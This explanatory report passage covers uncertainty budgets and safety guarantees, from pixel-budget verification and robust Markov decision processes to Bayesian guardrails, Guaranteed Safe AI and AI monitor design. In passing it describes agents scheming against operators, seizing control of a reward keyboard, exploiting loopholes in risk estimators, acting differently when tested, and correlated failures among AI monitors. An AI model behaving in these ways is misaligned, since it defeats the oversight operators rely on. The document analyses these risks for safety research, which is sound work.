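The guarantee assumes that an attacker or a faulty sensor changes at most t pixels. A change in lighting alters every pixel, and a drop of water on the lens alters many neighbouring ones, so both exceed the budget. Each proof also covers only one original image and its altered versions. It shows that they all get the same label, which may still be wrong.

The choice of unit also affects the guarantee. A pixel in a colour image has three values, so a budget of three pixels allows nine numbers to change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that their method could also limit the number of replaced words in a sentence, provided the network encodes each word separately. But replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the label should then change. A budget is useful for verification only if the changes it allows should not alter the correct answer.

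### Bounding the share of inputs that fail

*Probabilistic verification* starts from a probability distribution over the inputs and bounds the probability that the output is unsafe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) does this by dividing the range of inputs into boxes. The verifier splits any box that it cannot show to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe boxes contain 97% of the probability, the unsafe boxes 1% and the undecided boxes 2%, the probability of failure is between 1% and 3%. Further splitting narrows these bounds.

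A worst-case proof rules out every failure in the set, however unlikely the input. An upper bound of 3% on the probability of failure still allows failures, and the calculation may identify boxes in which every input fails. An attacker who can choose the input could therefore make the network fail every time. The bound also holds only if the inputs in use follow the assumed distribution.

Boetius and colleagues separate sound methods, whose bounds are certain once the distribution is given, from "probably sound" methods, whose bounds may be wrong with some chosen probability. Random testing gives probably sound results.

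| Claim | Can an input in the set fail? | Can bad luck make the claim wrong? | Does it need a distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | No | No | No |
| Proven failure probability below 1% | Yes | No | Yes, as a formula |
| 299 random tests without a failure | Yes | Yes, up to 5% of the time for a claim of "below 1%" | Yes, as a source of samples |

Certainty takes more computation. Even when all inputs are equally likely, the problem is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The algorithm by Boetius and colleagues still solved a set of test problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

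The same method can check fairness, for example by proving that a hiring network's acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants is at least 80% of its rate for advantaged ones. The distribution then describes the population of applicants. If it is inaccurate, the proof can be correct while the network treats real applicants unfairly.

In all these applications, the budget is an amount of probability, and the inputs have to follow the assumed distribution. A low failure rate for single inputs may not be enough when each output affects the next input. This is one reason the certified neural controller for a chemical reactor had a limit on its error in every state.

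### When every state may be at its worst

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model for a series of decisions. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action and the probabilities of the possible next states. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the rewards and probabilities are known only to lie in a given set, and the aim is to find the policy whose expected total reward is highest in the worst case.

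The set is usually assumed to be *rectangular*, meaning that each state has its own uncertainty set and every combination of values from these sets is possible. Some versions have a separate set for each action in each state. A rectangular set is the counterpart of the box. It makes the problem much easier because the planner can work backwards from the last step and find the worst case in each state separately. But it also allows every state to be at its worst at once, and Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) point out in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* that this rarely happens in practice.

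Suppose a boat owner decides each morning for five days whether to sail. Sailing earns 10 in good weather and loses 10 in a storm, while staying in harbour earns 4 in any weather. If a storm is possible every day, never sailing gives the best guaranteed total, 20. With no storms, sailing every day would earn 50.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Mannor and colleagues allow at most D deviations from the nominal model. In one of the two versions they consider, the deviating states are fixed in advance and the decision maker cannot see which they are. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even when the uncertain numbers in each state can vary only along a line segment, but an efficient solution exists if only the rewards are uncertain.

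The other version is tractable even with uncertain probabilities. An adversary can decide at each step whether to use a deviation, and the decision maker sees afterwards whether this happened. Both therefore know the remaining budget, d, and the planner can treat it as part of the state. Let v_t(s, d) be the best guaranteed reward from step t onward, starting in state s with d deviations left. Then

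v_t(s, d) = max over actions of min(N, W), where

N = nominal reward + nominal average of v_{t+1}(s′, d),
W = the lowest possible value, over the set for s, of reward + average of v_{t+1}(s′, d − 1),

and s′ is the next state. When d is zero, only N remains. The planner starts at the last step, where nothing more can be earned, and works backwards. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, the problem is easy to restate as a game in which both players have perfect information.

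For the boat with one storm still possible, the calculation gives the following guarantees.

| Days left | Stay in harbour today | Sail today | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 24 | 30 | 30 |

With four days left, for example, sailing into the storm loses 10 but leaves three safe days worth 30, for a total of 20. Sailing in good weather earns 10 and leaves three days with a guarantee of 12, for a total of 22. The guarantee is the smaller total, 20. Over five days, a budget of one storm raises the guarantee from 20 to 30.

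The same calculation can check an existing policy, including one that a computer has learned by trial and error. The planner uses that policy's action instead of the best one. A policy of always sailing guarantees 10 over three days, compared with 12 for the best policy. This method requires a list of all the states, which is impractical if each state is a camera image. Tracking the budget makes the list D + 1 times as long.

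Making the budget part of the state avoids the problem of fresh budgets in model predictive control. But as with the tank, a budget derived from a probability can run out while the risk continues. After one storm uses up the budget, the owner sails every day without protection, even if another storm is just as likely as before.

### How many deviations to allow

Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D. If deviations occur independently and their expected number is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ their total is at most

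m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

For 100 days with a 5% chance of a deviation on each, the expected number of deviations, m, is 5. For a risk of 1%, this gives a budget of 13, while an exact binomial calculation gives 11.

The method was tested on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. Ten customers come on an average day, but 20 come on occasional rush days. Stocking ten items costs 200 a day and stocking 20 costs 800, so being ready for a rush every day is expensive. But leaving ten customers unserved costs the shop a penalty of 700, as well as the lost sales.

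With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as the best policy for a shop that knows the probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, as the formula assumes, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when rushes cluster, for instance before a holiday.

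The budget counts the steps at which the world departs from the nominal model. It therefore suits occasional events better than permanent errors in the model. If the model has the wrong probabilities for a single state and the process visits that state 50 times, the error can use up 50 units of the budget. The guarantee also does not cover situations missing from the list of states.

The decision maker must also notice each deviation. A storm is obvious, but a day with 17 customers could be an ordinary busy day or something new. For such cases, Mannor and colleagues suggest counting every unusual day as a deviation and adding one or two units to the budget. They also describe a version in which small deviations use only part of a unit.

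### A budget on travel time

A budget can also limit a total amount instead of a number of events. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) plans routes for robots that must reach targets in a building before a deadline. A robot can choose its speed on each stretch, and driving faster makes a breakdown more likely. The planner maximizes the probability of reaching the target while keeping the expected travel time within the deadline.

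Each stretch may take up to 50% longer than planned, and the budget limits the sum of these delays over all stretches and speeds on the map. A delay increases the expected travel time by its length multiplied by the expected number of times the robot uses that stretch at that speed. Because this increase is linear in the delay, Chow and colleagues can use duality, as Bertsimas and Sim did, to turn the robust problem into an ordinary linear program.

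The table shows the calculated probability of success for one robot with a deadline of 237 time units.

| Budget, as a share of all possible delays | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.5% | 88.5% |
| 1% | 82.3% |
| 2.5% | 74.6% |
| 25% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss occurs before the budget reaches 3%, probably because a robot uses only a small part of the map, so a small share of all possible delays can slow down almost its entire route. A budget of 25% would give full protection and incur the full loss, even if a planner thought of it as moderate.

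The certificate covers only the average travel time, which includes robots that break down on the way. With a deadline of 175 time units and the full budget, simulated runs took 115 on average, but every robot that reached the target took 200. The average met the deadline only because nearly half of the robots broke down and stopped early. Chow and colleagues point out that the difference between the two times is small when the probability of success is high.

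The budget also covers only delays. The planner treats the probability of a breakdown at each speed as known, so an error in that probability can make the calculated probability of success wrong even if every delay stays within the budget.

To reach several targets, Chow and colleagues send more than one robot to each and assume the robots fail independently. With a deadline of 175, they needed at least 69 robots for an 80% chance of reaching every target, or 118 if the robots picked targets at random. Extra robots help much less when a common cause, such as smoke, can stop all of them.

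## Can a budget be placed on hypotheses about the world?

Mannor and colleagues' budget limits how often the world departs from a single nominal model. Often, though, several models fit the data and predict different outcomes. A planner can then list these hypotheses, give each a weight, and decide how many of them a plan must be safe under. Like Γ, this number can range from the nominal case, where the plan must be safe only under the most probable hypothesis, to full protection, where it must be safe under all of them.

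### Guaranteed safe AI

AI developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by testing, and testers can miss it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper argues that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do.

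Their proposal has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. Depending on the problem, the certificate may prove that the specification always holds or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. It may instead give only an estimate of such a limit, which becomes reliable as the computer gets more time.

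A proof that changing three pixels cannot alter a label needs no world model, but a proof that an action will not injure anyone does, because injury depends on what happens after the output. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. The levels in between include black-box simulators (level 1), models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) and models proven to agree with the laws of physics (level 4).

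### Uncertainty without agreed probabilities

Some things, such as human behaviour, have no probabilities that everyone would accept. This is called *Knightian uncertainty*. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model human behaviour with *nondeterminism*, where the world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for all of them. This is an uncertainty set of behaviours instead of numbers.

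A single world model can combine such sets with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot's brakes fail once in a million stops. The verifier looks for the pedestrian behaviour that makes a collision most likely, then calculates the probability of a collision in that case. If the set allowed the pedestrian to move at any speed, the robot could never safely enter the corridor.

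*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, also recommends imprecise probability, where the model contains a range of probability distributions instead of a single one. The aim is a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature.

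The guarantee still depends on the model being right. Suppose that at each step, if the model has held so far, it fails with probability at most ε. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy that the verifier has proven safe over n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to deploy the system for a short period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

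### Three hypotheses about one action

Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and three hypotheses about its effects are consistent with the data. Their weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and they predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, respectively. The table shows the estimated probability of harm under four rules, and whether a guardrail that blocks any action with an estimate above a fixed limit would allow this one.

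| Rule | Estimated harm | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all three | 1.17% | blocked | allowed |
| Most probable hypothesis only | 0.1% | allowed | allowed |
| Worst of the two most probable | 1% | blocked | allowed |
| Worst of all three | 50% | blocked | blocked |

The hypotheses and the data are the same in every row, so the verdict depends on the rule and the cutoff.

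If the weights are right, the average is the correct probability of harm for this one action. But about 85% of the average comes from the least probable hypothesis, whose weight is probably the hardest to estimate. If that weight should be 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the first hypothesis's weight is reduced by the same amount, the average rises to about 2.2% and the action exceeds the higher limit too.

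A cutoff on hypotheses also lacks the main advantage of a budget on independent errors, which is that such errors partly cancel. Only one hypothesis is true, and a wrong one affects every decision based on it. If the planner drops the third hypothesis and it is true, each such action causes harm half the time.

### Bounding harm under the true hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies guardrails of this kind. Each hypothesis starts with a *prior* weight. As data arrive, the guardrail multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* weights. Unlike set-membership identification, which removes a model only when the data contradict it, this method can reduce a weight gradually. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under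 the true hypothesis without knowing which one that is.

Their first result assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm, then uses the prediction from the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0008 and 0.01, so the guardrail selects the third hypothesis and estimates the probability of harm at 50%.

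With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest weight, and the estimate is then never too low. Let w\* and h\* be the weight and the harm probability of the true hypothesis, and let w and h be those of the selected one. Then

w\*h ≥ wh ≥ w\*h\*.

The first step holds because w\* is the largest weight, and the second because the selected hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*. However, the theorem does not specify how much data is needed before the protection begins.

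The second result allows conditions to change, as they do when an agent's own actions affect what it observes. It relies on the weight of the true hypothesis rarely falling very far. Suppose we toss a fair coin, having given equal prior weights to the hypotheses that it is fair and that it always lands heads. After one toss, the weight of the true hypothesis is 1/3 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The inverse of this weight is 3 or 1, which averages 2, the same as before the toss.

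Bengio and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of this inverse never rises. A standard inequality then implies that the true hypothesis's weight has at most a δ probability of ever falling below δ times its prior value. In the coin example, four heads in a row reduce the weight from 1/2 to 1/17. The probability of this is 6.25%, within the bound of about 12%.

The guardrail can therefore ignore hypotheses with very low weights. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. At α = 1 it keeps only the most probable hypothesis, and smaller values let in more. If

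α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one, for every action the agent considers.

In the example, the guardrail keeps all three hypotheses if α is at most 0.02, two if α is between 0.02 and about 0.082, and one if α is higher. Suppose each hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/3. For 90% confidence, α must be below 0.033, so the guardrail could drop the third hypothesis and estimate the harm at 1%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.017, so the guardrail keeps the third hypothesis and estimates the harm at 50%.

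Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that doesn't require a set of hypotheses. It is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In the example, the bound is 60% for 95% confidence and a vacuous 300% for 99% confidence.

### What the bounds assume

Both results require the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. To choose α, the designer also needs a lower limit on that weight. With a million equally weighted hypotheses and 95% confidence, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a single alarming hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in ten million is enough to block an action.

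Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head favours the first hypothesis by the same factor as each tail favours the second, so the balance of evidence drifts at random. The learner becomes almost certain of each hypothesis infinitely often, though both are wrong, and more data do not correct the error. If the observations are independent and one hypothesis on the list is closer to the truth than all the others, however, the learner's weights on the hypotheses do settle.

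The researchers leave it to future work to build a process that produces data about harm. They point out that a record of harm can differ from harm itself. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that tampering is harmful under the first hypothesis.

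### A test with an exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. The agent can see each arm's features but doesn't know which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of rewarded features, all equally likely at the start.

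If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected value of the best arm's average reward, so in a typical episode each pull of the best arm has about a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which puts profit in conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each guardrail and several limits on the probability of harm.

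When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that uses the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule that selects the largest product was about as cautious as a very low α, although the observations in this test were not independent.

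The theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. A designer who chooses a larger α to make the agent useful has to rely on test results instead.

Even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. By the union bound, a limit of 0.04% per step keeps the risk for the whole episode to at most 1%.

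In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires. However, when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Its overall record was good because it rarely underestimated the danger of the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters least.

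### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent itself, whereas a guardrail rejects actions that another system proposes. Their agent selects world models in order of posterior weight, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

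If three models have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the agent keeps one model when β is below 0.90, two when β is at least 0.90 but below 0.98, and all three when β is at least 0.98. Suppose an action earns 1 if it causes no harm and 0 if it does, while waiting always earns 0.9. An agent that keeps two models acts, because the worst-case value of acting is 0.99, but adding the third model lowers that value to 0.5, so the agent waits.

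An agent this cautious may never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

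Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened before, the designer can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause it as small as they want by setting β high enough. The mentor might still cause it first. The designer must know a limit on how complex a computation is needed to recognize the event, but does not have to define the event itself.

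Cohen's own summary (2020), also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gives an example of why keeping a second model can matter. An agent's data might fit both a model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and one in which its reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that considers only the second model would take control of the keyboard if it could. If it also considers the first, taking control has a low worst-case value because it would make the operators unhappy.

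Like the harm bounds, both proofs about the agent require the true world to be among its models. The calculation is also intractable for the very broad sets of models that Cohen and Hutter have in mind. Cohen adds that a higher β makes the agent wait for more observations before it acts and makes it less likely to outperform its mentor. He says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe.

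### When caution blocks everything

Caution over hypotheses adds little unless some model can distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs, one of which has a hidden security hole. If no model can distinguish that program from the rest, every program gets the same estimated chance of harm, say 1%. A limit of 0.5% blocks all 100, and a limit of 2% allows them all. Adding more pessimistic hypotheses raises all the estimates together, so it can only block more programs.

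If a model instead gave the faulty program a 90% chance of harm and the others 0.01%, a limit anywhere between those figures would work, even without extra caution. Critics can therefore argue that the hard part is building such a model, which may have to understand programs about as well as the AI system that wrote them. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

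Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that many uses need only a narrow model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system operates. For instance, to prove that two parts of a machine never run at the same time, the verifier doesn't need to predict what customers will do with the product.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The post concedes that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a simplified model can be useful but not that it can support a guarantee.

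The post also proposes safeguards for when the model is wrong. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup controller if they differ. The verifier then only has to prove that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover it, and it can check this a few steps at a time. This works for a robot that can stop, but no backup controller can undo some actions, such as publishing dangerous information.

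Finally, defenders expect models to improve, partly because AI systems can help build them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may not be able to read, audit or trust an accurate model inside an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that a specification such as "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model. The reply is therefore much more convincing for machines and software than for open-ended assistants.

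### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's first plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through *gatekeepers*, which verify its outputs before they take effect.

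By November 2025, however, ARIA had stopped its search for a team for an £18 million project to develop the specialized AI systems that this plan required. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities would therefore probably exist soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

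It also dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

In the May 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still wants the tools to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility has a weight, and Knightian uncertainty, where there are no weights. She cites an earlier American programme as evidence that verified software can resist attack. In that programme, components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

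ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each finished system. This is one of the narrower uses that defenders have in mind, because the model only has to cover the software, the hardware it runs on and what an attacker can do. Each proof holds only under its stated assumptions and threat model, and the attacking team can look for weaknesses these leave out.

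## Which tuning devices keep an AI safety proof sound?

A proof can limit the probability of harm while its assumptions hold, but it cannot establish how likely they are to hold. A short inequality accounts for both:

P(harm) ≤ P(reality lies outside the set) + (highest probability of harm inside the set).

The proof limits the probability of harm only inside the uncertainty set, so the inequality counts every case outside it as harmful.

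Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm inside the set to 10⁻⁹, but the evidence supports a coverage of 99%. The bound on the total probability of harm is then about 1%, and a stricter proof can lower it by at most one billionth. To bring the bound down to about one in a million, developers need evidence that conditions fall outside the set in fewer than one in a million cases. By the 3/ε rule, that takes about three million cases in which conditions never fall outside the set.

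The actual risk can be far below this bound because many departures do no harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore multiply the chance that a safety argument is flawed by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. In their example, the reported probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

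"Probing the Improbable" describes a rate of one flawed argument in 1,000 as optimistic. One estimate suggests that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation, and machine-checked proofs mainly guard against calculation errors.

Coverage of 99% can mean that the true values fall outside the uncertainty set on one day in 100, which adds up to about ten bad days over 1,000 days. It can also mean that there is a 1% chance that the model behind the set is wrong. Under this second meaning, there would most likely be no bad days, but if the model is wrong, the set fails on all 1,000 days and in every copy of the system.

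### Six devices compared

| Device | Does the proof stay sound? | Does coverage weaken? | Evidence needed for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter calculation | Yes, if the new bound also has a proof | No | The same as before |
| Correct structure | Yes | Not if the excluded cases are impossible | Physical or design evidence that they are impossible |
| Recourse | Yes, if each decision uses only information available by then | No | The same as before, plus evidence that sensors and actuators respond in time |
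| Removal of contradicted models | Yes | Not if the noise limit is right and the true model is on the list | Independent checks of the noise limit and of changes over time |
| Budget based on a probability | Yes, under the assumed error model | Yes, by a calculated amount | Tests of the error model, especially of independence, or representative held-out cases |
| Budget set by judgement | Yes, for the cases it allows | Yes, by an unknown amount | New tests after the budget is fixed |

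All six proofs and a proof with a budget of zero can stay sound, because soundness concerns only the allowed cases. The safety claim becomes false when someone quotes the proof's figure as the total risk and leaves out the coverage.

A tighter calculation keeps the same protection but takes more time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes systems that calculate, during operation, which states a controller could reach. A loose calculation makes the system switch to its cautious backup too early, but if a more precise one does not finish before the next control step, the safety check fails.

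When a budget is based on a probability, the terms of the inequality must be defined differently. With 100 independent errors of +1 or −1, the real values always lie outside a budgeted set with Γ = 59.5, so the first term would be 100% and the bound would be useless. The planner should instead use the error model in place of the set. The second term is then the binomial bound of 10⁻⁹, and the first is the chance that the errors are not independent and symmetric. If that chance is 1%, the total is again about 1%.

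A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, often contains budgets set by judgement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example for an AI agent that writes code at a company called RobotCorp. The probability of harm without human malice must be less than 1 in 20,000, and this budget is split equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent works against its operators.

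Scheming could cause harm through the company's products or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The safety case does not specify how to divide the allowed risk between these two paths, but its claim for the product path already uses the full 1 in 40,000. If direct actions received the same allowance, scheming alone could use up the entire 1 in 20,000 allowance. Dividing the risk sets a target for each part of the argument, but the developer still needs evidence that each part meets its target. A designer who chooses a cutoff on hypotheses only to keep a guardrail useful also needs evidence to support that cutoff.

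### When the system selects the omitted cases

A boat owner's plans don't affect the weather, but an AI planner's choice of action can affect how wrong its prediction is. The planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), this optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and errors can accumulate over a long predicted sequence.

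Suppose 1,000 plans are equally risky, and a model estimates the risk of each with an independent, normally distributed error. Engineers add a margin of three standard deviations to every estimate. The margin is large enough 99.87% of the time for a plan chosen at random, but it is too small 74% of the time for the plan with the lowest estimate.

A margin of about 4.3 standard deviations would cover all 1,000 plans at once with 99% probability. The increase is modest, but engineers can calculate it only if they know how many plans the system can consider and how likely extreme errors are. For a system that can write any program, the number of plans is practically unlimited.

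Training can make the problem worse by teaching an agent to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk. Bengio and colleagues list ruling this out as an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to safety specifications. A stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail when a capable system optimizes against it.

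A worst-case proof covers every case in the set, so selection cannot defeat it there, but selection does make the coverage term larger than random testing suggests. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses probabilities for natural variables, such as the weather, and reasonable worst cases for adversarial variables, such as the actions of people trying to defeat the safeguards. Adversarial variables are those whose values depend strongly on the system. By the same reasoning, a verifier should use the worst case for the AI system's own choices.

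### Shared failures among AI agents

Developers may also count on redundancy, for example by having three AI monitors check each action. If each monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions and the misses are independent, all three miss only one in a million. Three copies of one model that receive the same input may miss exactly the same actions, so together they still miss 1%. Different instructions for each copy may help, but if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness in the shared model, all three still miss at least 0.5% of dangerous actions.

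Suppose a developer runs 1,200 copies of one agent and assumes that each has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving. The expected number of misbehaving copies is 60, so a budget of 100, more than five standard deviations higher, looks generous. But if one cause can affect every copy, only a budget of 1,200 covers the worst case. As in the example of ten groups of errors, the budget has to count causes instead of agents. To measure how much failures overlap, developers can give different models the same difficult cases and count the cases that more than one model fails, as Knight and Leveson did with programs.

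### When deployment changes the data

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume conditions will change after deployment, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. For example, if human drivers learn that autonomous cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them. A million safe miles driven before that change would then be weaker evidence of safety. An AI system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

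He and colleagues add three possible errors to the failure rate observed in simulation: the sampling error from a limited number of tests, the differences between the simulated and real system, and the differences between the simulated and real environment. Suppose three million simulated tests without a failure limit the sampling error to one in a million, but differences in the environment could raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points. The total is then about 0.1%, and more simulated tests cannot reduce it.

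### Limits that an adversary cannot exceed

A budget enforced by a physical or cryptographic limit does not need a probability. A hardware limiter can cap a robot's speed whatever its software requests. An agent that holds only one of the three secret keys required to authorize a payment cannot make the payment alone. Selection and shared causes do not weaken such a limit, as long as it covers every way the agent can act and nobody can steal the other keys.

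An adversarial budget can also limit the number of corrupted sensors. Suppose several sensors measure the same distance and an attacker can falsify at most q of them. With 2q + 1 sensors, the middle reading always lies within the range of the unfalsified readings. With only 2q, half may read 3 metres and the other half 9, and there is no way to calculate from the readings which half was falsified.

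*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies this problem for linear systems whose sensors may measure different things. A controller can work out the system's state if the readings still determine it after any 2q sensors are removed. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives conditions for when the attacker can also corrupt the control inputs.

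*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the result to learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where a monitor switches control to a backup if the network nears an unsafe state. The monitor only has to determine whether the network is safe, which is easier than determining its full state. In one example network, checking only for safety raised the number of corrupted measurement channels the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on the safety limit. With three counters that the attacker could not influence, the number rose from two to six, because those counters alone were enough to determine the state.

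Cryptography proves who sent a reading, but a phone can accurately report a problem that its owner caused on purpose. Al-Eryani also proves that a monitor that relies only on the agents' own messages cannot tolerate any corrupted channels. An AI monitor that judges agents by what they write therefore needs some evidence that the agents cannot alter, such as a log kept by separate hardware.

### Monitors with a safe fallback

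If nothing enforces an assumption, a monitor may be able to detect when it fails. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates what a neural network that interprets sensor data must get right for the rest of the system to be safe. Proving that the network always gets this right is infeasible, so a monitor checks the network's outputs during operation. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car that must keep checking whether visibility and road conditions remain within the limits of its safety tests.

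If false alarms do no harm, a monitor changes the inequality to

P(harm) ≤ P(departure) × (miss rate + fallback failure rate) + (highest probability of harm inside the set).

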